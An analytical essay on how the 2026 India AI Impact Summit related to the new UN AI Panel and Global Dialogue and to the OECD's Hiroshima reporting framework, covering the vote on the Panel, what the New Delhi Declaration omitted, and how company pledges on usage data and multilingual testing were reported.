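# The India AI Impact Summit and the United Nations processes on AI governance

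## The summits, the UN bodies and the OECD before February 2026

The Indian government held the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of AI summits and the first in a country of the Global South. When it opened, three sets of institutions were working on AI internationally. The summits brought together governments and companies invited by a host country, and produced voluntary declarations and pledges. The United Nations, with 193 member states, had just appointed a scientific panel on AI and was preparing its first worldwide meeting on governing it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, had written principles for AI policy and worked with India and others through a partnership on AI. Their memberships overlapped,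 and none had produced anything on AI that was legally binding on states.

### How the summits worked

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. It has no founding treaty, fixed membership or secretariat (a permanent office that keeps the records and prepares the next meeting). *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, reports that countries volunteer to host ad hoc and that each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. According to the memo, the main subject of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities.

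Who was invited to each summit depended heavily on the host. Britain invited 28 participants to the ministerial day at Bletchley, including China and the European Union, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second day to agree a further statement on safety testing. South Korea, which organised the next summit with Britain, kept the same 28. France expected more than 90 countries and added tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

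Companies, researchers and civil society groups attend the summits, but only governments sign the closing declarations. Companies make their pledges in separate documents. In Seoul, AI developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments got them to promise to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. Such a deadline serves some of the functions a secretariat would serve elsewhere, but no office is responsible for checking pledges after a host's turn ends.

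Velasco and colleagues considered this looseness both a strength and a weakness. A government that can build a summit around its own priorities has good reason to put effort into it, and the early summits got the attention of heads of government. But subjects shift from year to year, and unfinished work can lapse if the next host has no interest in it.

India used the freedom that the format gave it. Its government organised the programme around three pillars, People, Planet and Progress, which it called Sutras, and under them seven themes, or Chakras, each with its own working group. The seven groups dealt with:

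- the use of AI for growth in the economy and for the social good
- wider access to the resources that AI depends on
- social inclusion and empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- people's skills, under the name "human capital"
- AI in science
- resilience, together with innovation and efficiency

According to Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*, a government notice of a session on 10 January 2026, the working groups brought together governments, international organisations and experts to identify problems, share good practice and produce results that others could act on. Because international organisations could take part, UN agencies and the OECD may have been able to help prepare the summit through these groups.

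### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended that the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a policy dialogue open to every country. Member states included both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future.

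The Compact committed states to creating the two bodies but left their terms for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called "arduous". The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, a first full draft on 19 March, and a fifth reading of that draft by 12 May. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025, without a vote according to the UN General Assembly record.

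Adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on having its objection counted, but states may still disagree about what the UN should do about AI. In 2024, the United States and China each promoted an AI resolution at the General Assembly. Natorski found that at first mostly developed countries sponsored the American text and developing countries the Chinese one, although states later adopted both by consensus. During the negotiation of the Compact, the Group of 77 developing countries and China had also insisted that states lead the process. Resolution 79/325 contains something for each of these groups.

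### The Panel

The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel). The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. They assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by synthesising and analysing existing research. The Panel's mandate does not cover conducting its own experiments or testing models. The mandates of both new UN bodies exclude military AI.

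The Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria for the Panel, hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The list had to balance regions and genders and include candidates from developing countries, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The open call, from 25 September to 31 October 2025, drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, this time by a vote, days before the summit.

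Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these rules are in tension, because the Panel has to balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. A list of the 40 most cited AI researchers would probably fail the geographical test, and a list that governments drew up among themselves would lack independence.

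The main safeguard is that candidates must declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those declarations up to date. The General Assembly did not specify which interests disqualify a candidate, and did not bar employees of AI companies. A second safeguard covers the Panel's findings, which the United Nations says need no UN review or approval. It also says that the Panel's secretariat, which draws on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, does not direct the scientific work. Whether these safeguards are enough was still disputed after the Panel had started work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) held in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the nature of the Panel's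 independence was unresolved.

Both bodies are weaker on funding. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The UN must make these contributions public.

The Panel must give governments one summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs if it sees a need. It presents the report at the annual UN meeting on AI governance. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the United Nations says the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. For example, the Panel could report how well a certain kind of safety test predicts failures in use, and what happened in countries that required the test,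 but it could not tell governments to require it.

### The Dialogue

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), is a recurring meeting. All UN member states may attend, along with companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups. The UN General Assembly gave it seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI
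- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governing it
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The UN list overlaps a fair amount with the seven Indian working groups, especially on safety and on access to the technology. However, none of the Indian groups had human rights or the compatibility of national rules in its title, and the UN list has no heading for AI in science.

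The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. The General Assembly scheduled the 2026 Dialogue alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, an ITU event in Geneva that is not part of the AI summit series despite the similar name. The 2027 Dialogue will accompany a UN forum on science and technology in New York. The programme consists of speeches by governments, a session for all participants, thematic discussions and the presentation of the Panel's report. Each year the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developing and one from a developed country, who identify the main topics and write a summary at the end.

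That summary, the Dialogue's only regular product, is the co-chairs' own account of what they heard, including where they think views converged. Delegations do not negotiate its wording, vote on it or sign it, so a government that dislikes a passage has no need to block it and takes on no obligation by participating. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, points out that a summary nobody negotiated carries less political weight. I think both are right, because leaving the summary unnegotiated keeps reluctant states in the Dialogue but also makes the result easy for them to ignore.

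The resolution comes closest to negotiation in its plan for the second Dialogue, in 2027, whose co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings would not be law, but they will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session, where states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. In February 2026, both UN bodies were new, had no power to bind a state and faced a review of their mandates the following year.

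### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD had worked on AI for longer. In 2019 it adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 endorsed principles based on them that year. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started separately in 2020 to connect AI research with policy, with 15 founding members including India. It grew to 29 members but struggled, which Natorski attributed to French and Canadian dominance, uncertain budgets and an unclear mandate. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a meeting in New Delhi, while India chaired GPAI.

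Since the merger, India has had a full voice in GPAI without belonging to the OECD, which houses the partnership. GPAI members take part "on equal footing", according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The partnership took in all OECD members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore), for a total of 44, and the OECD lists Malta and Saudi Arabia as joining in February 2026. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. The OECD also runs a voluntary reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI, which became important to the pledges made in New Delhi.

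### A proposed division of labour

Velasco and colleagues argued that the summits, unlike the other forums, could focus on advanced AI, which they defined as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful ones in existence. They argued that the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the UN all dealt with AI in general, and that no forum was dedicated to these systems. The memo had 30 authors, from universities and institutes in Europe, North America and China and from Google DeepMind. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation, according to its front matter. One author was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the Panel elected as a co-chair in March 2026.

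They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and bring together a core group of countries, chosen by criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers and regulatory experience. Their tentative list had 16 members, including the United States, China, the European Union and India. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest, and the host would set its agenda. A "troika" of the past, present and next hosts, supported by a small permanent team, would maintain continuity between summits.

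The case for a small core group is that it can decide faster than a meeting of every country, which finds agreement harder and tends towards weaker texts. But a small group has less legitimacy and looks like a rich countries' club. The memo also accepts that a separate track might divide AI governance artificially, but concludes that the risks of advanced systems are distinctive enough to justify one.

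This left the UN mainly with the broad agenda of the Global Digital Compact and the participation of all states, including those with no advanced AI industry. The summits would contribute their findings to the Dialogue, and the two sides would coordinate their calendars and share information. The UN would also give the summits some of the legitimacy they lacked because their guest lists were selective.

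The General Assembly never adopted such a division. Resolution 79/325, which came some months after the memo, lists safe and trustworthy AI as the Dialogue's first topic, with no exception for the most capable systems, and does not mention the AI summit series or the OECD. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* urged the UN to build on the summits' momentum and avoid duplicating their work, and noted that the resolution left open how global efforts would connect with regional and national ones. Others wanted the UN to do the work that the memo had reserved for the summits. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue itself produce a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, and a negotiated declaration on AI and information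 integrity. The Dialogue's format, two days of discussion and a summary by the co-chairs, was poorly suited to producing either.

India's programme also departed from the memo. Judging by the titles of its seven working groups, only the one on safe and trusted AI clearly belonged in Track 1. Most of the others covered topics that the memo had assigned to Track 2, and many of those topics were also on the UN's list.

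## What governments said and signed in New Delhi

### The vote on the Panel

On 12 February 2026, four days before the summit opened, the UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. It had created the Panel six months earlier without a vote. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

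The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission. It reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had chosen the Panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

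The charge of overreach is hard to support, because the Panel's mandate allows it only to assess existing research, not to prescribe policy. The complaint about how members were selected is stronger. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had independently reviewed the candidates. But all three reviewers belong to the UN system, and the General Assembly then voted on the 40 names as a single list.

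Ukraine abstained because it objected to one name on that list, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate supported the Panel but said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting includes no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia.

Most of America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The supporters wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat helping countries with little AI capacity as a core issue. Britain wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence.

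### Guterres and the UN events

Guterres arrived in New Delhi the following week. In his speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he announced that the Panel now had its members, described the Dialogue as a place where every country would have a voice, and told the delegates, "Your discussions here will culminate in the Global Dialogue." This was his hope. No procedure had been agreed for it, and the Indian government had not committed to sending the summit's results to Geneva.

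Guterres's most concrete proposal was a Global Fund on AI, with a target of 3 billion US dollars, to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, traces the idea to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and to a report on voluntary financing that he sent to the General Assembly in July 2025. In that report, the fund was meant to guarantee every country a minimum of computing power, skills, data and models, and a national AI strategy.

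Guterres called 3 billion dollars a small price, and it is small beside private investment in AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly 700 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2026. Guyana's representative welcomed the fund but doubted that money was the first need. He said that officials in many small countries did not know what AI could do for their countries and could not judge the products vendors offered. His own government had bought a model to read medical scans and could not tell whether it was the best one on the market.

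The UN also held events around the summit. On 18 February the Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, invited governments, companies and other groups to a two-hour consultation at UN House in New Delhi. According to the United Nations' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), its subject was how the Dialogue could become a "convergence point" for existing global and regional work on AI governance. The co-chairs later counted it as the first consultation on their roadmap for the Dialogue, and thanked the participants in their invitation to a further consultation, *United Nations Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Holding the first consultation during the summit was practical because the co-chairs needed to hear from companies, researchers and civil society groups before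 July, and thousands of people from these groups were already in the city.

On 20 February Guterres spoke about the role of science in governing AI at an event "on the margins" of the summit, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). He argued that AI was developing faster than governments could understand or regulate it. UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026) quotes him as saying that policy "cannot be built on guesswork". The Panel was supposed to supply a common set of facts before the Dialogue met.

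But the summit series already had a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had published shortly before. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report and would soon become a co-chair of the Panel, was in New Delhi to present it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as a synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Those subjects make up much of what the General Assembly had asked the Panel to assess.

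### The leaders who wanted the UN, and the American reply

The heads of state and government spoke at a plenary session on 19 February. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) contains a machine-generated transcript that is garbled in places. Its wording is less reliable than that of a published speech, but the leaders' positions are clear enough.

President Lula of Brazil made the fullest case for the UN. He said Brazil also discussed AI in the BRICS group, in GPAI, and in a Chinese initiative to create an international organisation for cooperation on AI, but that "none of these forums replaces the universality of the United Nations". He praised the Global Digital Compact for establishing the Panel. His reason was the concentration of power. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing capacity and capital, and in his view only an organisation that includes every state could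 set terms the others would accept as fair. Spain's representative also called the UN "our vehicle of choice" for an inclusive global framework, and offered to host the Panel's first meeting.

Other governments supported the UN without asking that it take precedence over the summits. Estonia's representative described the Dialogue as an inclusive platform and promised to work hard as its co-facilitator. The Netherlands said it was pursuing international governance through the Global Digital Compact, the Dialogue and a separate series of conferences on military AI. Finland welcomed both new UN bodies.

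Switzerland proposed to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, the year the Dialogue moves to New York, and to work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Its representative said that while countries took turns hosting the summit, "the conversation needs a steady anchor", and offered Geneva, where the ITU and many other UN agencies have their headquarters. He did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

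Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, chaired the session and said little about institutions. He proposed a framework for training data that would respect countries' sovereignty over their data, safety rules that outsiders could see and check, and clear human values to guide AI systems. He wanted the priorities of the Global South at the centre of AI governance but did not assign any of this work to the UN.

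Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke the next day. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He singled out the Dialogue, which had not yet met, as one of too many international forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted regulation to be national and fitted to particular uses of AI, and he accepted that the public would not trust the technology without safeguards.

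Kratsios and Guterres were closer on what developing countries lacked than their speeches suggest. Kratsios named shortages of finance and technical skill as barriers, and Guterres's fund would address both. They disagreed about who should provide the help. The American programmes ran through US agencies such as the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, along with a new World Bank fund, and were meant to help countries import American chips, cloud services and models. A new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to the importing countries. Guterres wanted governments and companies to pay into a common fund that was not tied to any country's products. Governments at the summit did not have to choose between the two offers, but the American one was further along, with agencies already in charge of it.

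### What the Declaration leaves out

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published after the summit, is short and has one passage for each of the seven working groups. Most passages open with a general statement, for example that affordable access to AI resources matters, and then refer to a product of the summit such as a charter, a playbook or a set of principles. Governments mostly "take note" of these products, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In diplomatic usage, "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a government can sign without committing itself to any of the products.

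The text does not mention the United Nations, the Panel, the Dialogue or the Global Digital Compact. The closest reference is a preamble clause in which the signatories promise to build shared understanding "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" and "while respecting national sovereignty". "Complementarity" implies that the summit's work should not replace other initiatives. But the clause could cover the UN, the OECD, the G7 or a private foundation, and it does not make anyone responsible for coordination.

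Governments had referred to the UN's work more explicitly at each of the earlier summits. At Bletchley in 2023 they resolved to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which is close to the Indian wording. In Seoul they named the UN and the OECD and welcomed the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to starting both the Panel and the Dialogue. The New Delhi text returns to the vagueness of 2023, when neither body existed. By February 2026 the General Assembly had created both and had appointed the Panel's members only a week before.

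The vocabulary changed as well. CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that "risk" and "safety" recur in the Bletchley conclusions but are absent from the Indian text. The word "governance" is also absent from the Indian text. The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes the Paris signatories as wanting AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Of those seven adjectives, only "open" (in "open-source"), "secure" and "trustworthy" appear in the New Delhi text.

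Two documents from Brussels show that the text had taken this form by 10 February. On that day the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to the member states' telecommunications working party. Three days later the Council circulated the same text for the European Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf. Apart from language corrections and the list of signatories, it matches the final version. Negotiators therefore removed no reference to the UN in the last nine days. The draft also left out the UN before the General Assembly's vote of 12 February, so the omission cannot have been a response to the American objection there.

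The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. The DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing from an advisory firm, reports that the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of shared tools and benchmarks, was originally to be called the "AI Safety Commons". Negotiators had already changed the name by the February draft. They may also have removed a mention of the UN, or the earlier version may never have had one.

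### Why the United States signed

The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the Declaration in New Delhi a year later. An obvious explanation is that Washington could not accept the mention of the UN in the Paris text, and the Indian text left it out.

There is good evidence for part of this. According to The Wire, the *Financial Times* cited an unnamed official who said that the Paris wording on international collaboration and multilateralism had put the Americans off. In the eight days up to 20 February 2026, the US government voted against the Panel's membership, called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach, and attacked the Dialogue by name at the summit. It would have been very unlikely to endorse a text that welcomed those two bodies. CEPA considers the Declaration's broad support deliberate, because the text creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or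 liability. Brookings sees the American endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies.

But the United States' refusal, followed by its signature on a changed text, does not show which change mattered. Besides the references to the UN, the new text dropped language on safety, inclusion and governance, the kind of language the Trump administration had also objected to. The United States also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the wording. It was courting India as a partner and customer, and during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains.

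Britain's decision to sign is also hard to explain this way. It too refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, but it did not object to the Panel, whose appointment its delegate had supported in the General Assembly. The British government said in Paris that it could not agree to all parts of the declaration, and CEPA reports that it considered the text too weak on security. Leaving out the UN would not have addressed either complaint.

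Besides the UN, the Declaration also leaves out the OECD and the G7, although the United States belongs to both, and it does not refer to the earlier summits. India may have wanted a document about its own initiatives, or drafters may have dropped every institution because naming the others without the UN would have looked like a snub. The evidence suggests at most that the United States would probably not have signed a text that referred warmly to the Panel or the Dialogue. It does not establish that anyone removed such a reference to get the American signature.

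### The reported European reservation

The EU endorsed the Declaration, but DGA Group describes it as "reportedly withholding support for specific deliverables it viewed as duplicating existing UN mechanisms". If so, the EU was defending the UN's role at the same summit where the United States was attacking it. DGA Group does not identify its source or the deliverables.

Official EU documents do not settle the matter. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) mentions no reservation, but it discusses only the Declaration, as do the Council's papers. The charter, the playbooks and the other products are separate documents. Because signatories only took note of most of them, the EU could have declined to support some without contradicting its signature.

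The claim is plausible because the EU had backed the Panel in the General Assembly and several of the Indian products deal with access and skills, which are also on the UN's agenda. So far, though, it rests on a single sentence from one consultancy, which cites no source.

### The endorsers

Published counts of the endorsers range from 88 to 92, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit. UN India reported 88 countries and international organisations on 23 February. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89. The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 92. CEPA wrote of "some 91 countries", while Brookings wrote that the United States had joined 91 others, which makes 92.

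The 92 consist of 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor rural areas, although some accounts describe them all as countries. IFAD is the only UN body on either list. The ITU and UNESCO, which help to run the Panel's secretariat, are absent. The UN itself is also absent, even though its Secretary-General spoke at the opening.

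The 90 states are a little under half of the UN's members, and fewer than the 117 that voted for the Panel. They include all 27 EU members, China, Russia and Iran. Of the four states that had voted against the Panel's list or abstained, the United States, Paraguay and Ukraine signed. Estonia and El Salvador were preparing the first Dialogue, but only Estonia endorsed the Declaration.

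## How company pledges were tied to OECD reporting

The Declaration does not mention the OECD, but companies at the same summit made voluntary pledges, and the suggested place to report their progress was a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (the Commitments), on 19 February 2026.

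### The two pledges

In one pledge, companies agreed to publish aggregate statistics on how people use their AI systems, without identifying users. India's IT ministry wanted evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. In the other pledge, companies agreed to test how well their systems work in different languages and cultural settings, and to develop tests with local partners where a language is under-represented. They remain free to choose their own tools and methods, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes.

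The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy briefing, lists eleven signatories, of which seven are North American (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket AI). TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the same companies except Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese developer, although China endorsed the Declaration.

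According to a briefing by The Asia Group, a consultancy, progress is "expected to be reported through established transparency mechanisms", such as the Hiroshima framework. This is a paraphrase, and the official wording may be firmer or looser. But it reads as a suggestion rather than a duty, which fits the rest of the Commitments. A company can use another channel or none, and nobody can penalise it. The only deadline in the briefing is for the usage statistics, which companies are to publish by the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027.

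### How the Hiroshima framework works

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. In December its digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. At first, outsiders could not tell whether a company followed the code. In March 2024 the ministers, meeting in Trento, Italy, promised to work with the OECD to develop a way of monitoring it. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, in connection with the Paris summit.

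To take part, an organisation must come from an OECD country, a GPAI country or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Indian companies qualify through GPAI. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 13 countries whose companies could not report even though their governments supported the Hiroshima Process through its "Friends Group". Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates were among them.

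The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- internal governance and the handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- research on safety and on risks to society
- wider public benefits

A company fills in the form online, which takes about three to four hours according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD then publishes the answers on its website under the company's name. It does not review, screen, verify or redact them, and the company alone is responsible for their accuracy. The OECD also states that taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code. The OECD provides a common set of questions, a public archive and an occasional analysis of the answers.

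*Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the publication of the first 19 reports to April 2025. By the end of that year there were 25. The OECD's list shows no more until 2 October 2026, when 31 appeared. Four more followed in November, bringing the total to 60 reports from 44 organisations by 30 November 2026. Ten of the 35 new reports came from French organisations, which had submitted none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and its government had promoted the revised framework.

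### What the first reports were worth

Bogen and her co-authors came mostly from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. They published their study a month before the New Delhi summit. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent AI developers or users in general.

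Organisations that reported said the main benefit was internal, because filling in the form made them work out who was responsible for which risk, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Some also expected the reports to win the trust of business customers, who could use them to compare suppliers.

The reports were less useful to outsiders. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on models, so the reports were hard to compare. Most reports did not separate current practices from planned ones. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which organisations could answer by saying they had a policy. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, also linked the reports' wide variation to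 the form's lack of structure.

About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. For example, Anthropic (2025) answered the opening question, on how it classifies risks, by directing readers to a section of its website. Anthropic last updated that section in July 2026, so readers who go there today may find a different answer from the one it gave in 2025.

The study discloses some conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, give unrestricted money to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. These ties are a reason for some caution about the benefits the study describes, but hardly about its criticisms.

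Brookings presented the study at an event called *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), where India's ambassador to Washington, Vinay Mohan Kwatra, said the summit should move from commitments towards outcomes. On 17 February the OECD, the Japanese ministry, the Indian IT company Infosys and Microsoft held a session on the framework in New Delhi. Vaishnaw announced the Commitments two days later.

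### The pledges in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It had tested the new form with organisations from seven countries. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft, which signed the Commitments, had worked in the OECD-led task force that developed the form.

The new form has more boxes to tick and fewer questions that call for a written answer. It also marks whether each question suits model developers, companies that build applications or companies that only use AI. In the first version, a company described in its own words how it classified risks. Now it chooses from a list that includes keeping an internal classification, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and following an external standard. This makes reports easier to compare, but a ticked box alone gives less information than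 a good written answer.

The best-established link between the pledges and OECD reporting is in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which quotes the Commitments in its notes to two items. The OECD had therefore added both pledges to its form a little over three months after the summit.

The pledge on languages appears under question 2, on how an organisation finds and evaluates risks. One of the boxes is for "multilingual and cross-cultural evaluation", including work with local institutes, and has a space for details. Suppose a company has tested its model in Hindi, Tamil and Swahili with a university in each region. It could tick this box and name the languages and universities. Several other questions have room for more:

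- Question 7 has a table of tools and measures for each stage of an AI system's life, where the company could enter its language tests under "verify and validate".
- Question 15 covers public documentation. The company could say that it publishes summaries of its test results and give a link.
- Question 16 is about sharing evaluation results with governments, researchers and others.
- Question 28 covers research, including research on whether data are representative.

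A reader could open the link, ask the universities whether they took part and, if the company had released both the tests and the model, rerun the tests. If the company only ticked the box and wrote a sentence, the reader could verify only that it had made the claim. The form does not require the company to give scores, compare the results with English or name the languages it left out. The pledge covers only "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", so a company could keep it by testing languages in which its model already does well. An empty box could mean either that the company ran no such tests or that it left them out of its report.

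The item also fits awkwardly in a section on risk, because the pledge covers quality as well as risk. For example, it covers how useful a chatbot's farming advice is in Tamil, as well as whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice in that language.

In question 20, the company states whether it publishes statistics from anonymised usage data, answering yes, no or not applicable, and then links to or describes what it has published. This promise is easier to check because readers can see whether the statistics exist, though their accuracy is harder to judge because the company holds the underlying records.

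At least two signatories were publishing such data outside the OECD form. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued six editions of its Economic Index, based on millions of anonymised conversations with its Claude models, and had released the underlying data. Microsoft estimated that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North and 15.4% in the South had used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoinGeek's *Global AI adoption climbs 1.5% in Q1 2026* (2026). Both would support a "yes" to question 20. But Anthropic started its index in February 2025, a year before the summit, so the index is poor evidence that the pledge changed what companies do.

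### Which signatories have reported

The OECD's list shows which of the eleven companies had submitted reports by 30 November 2026:

| Signatories | Report published in 2025 | Report published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Very probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket AI | No | No |

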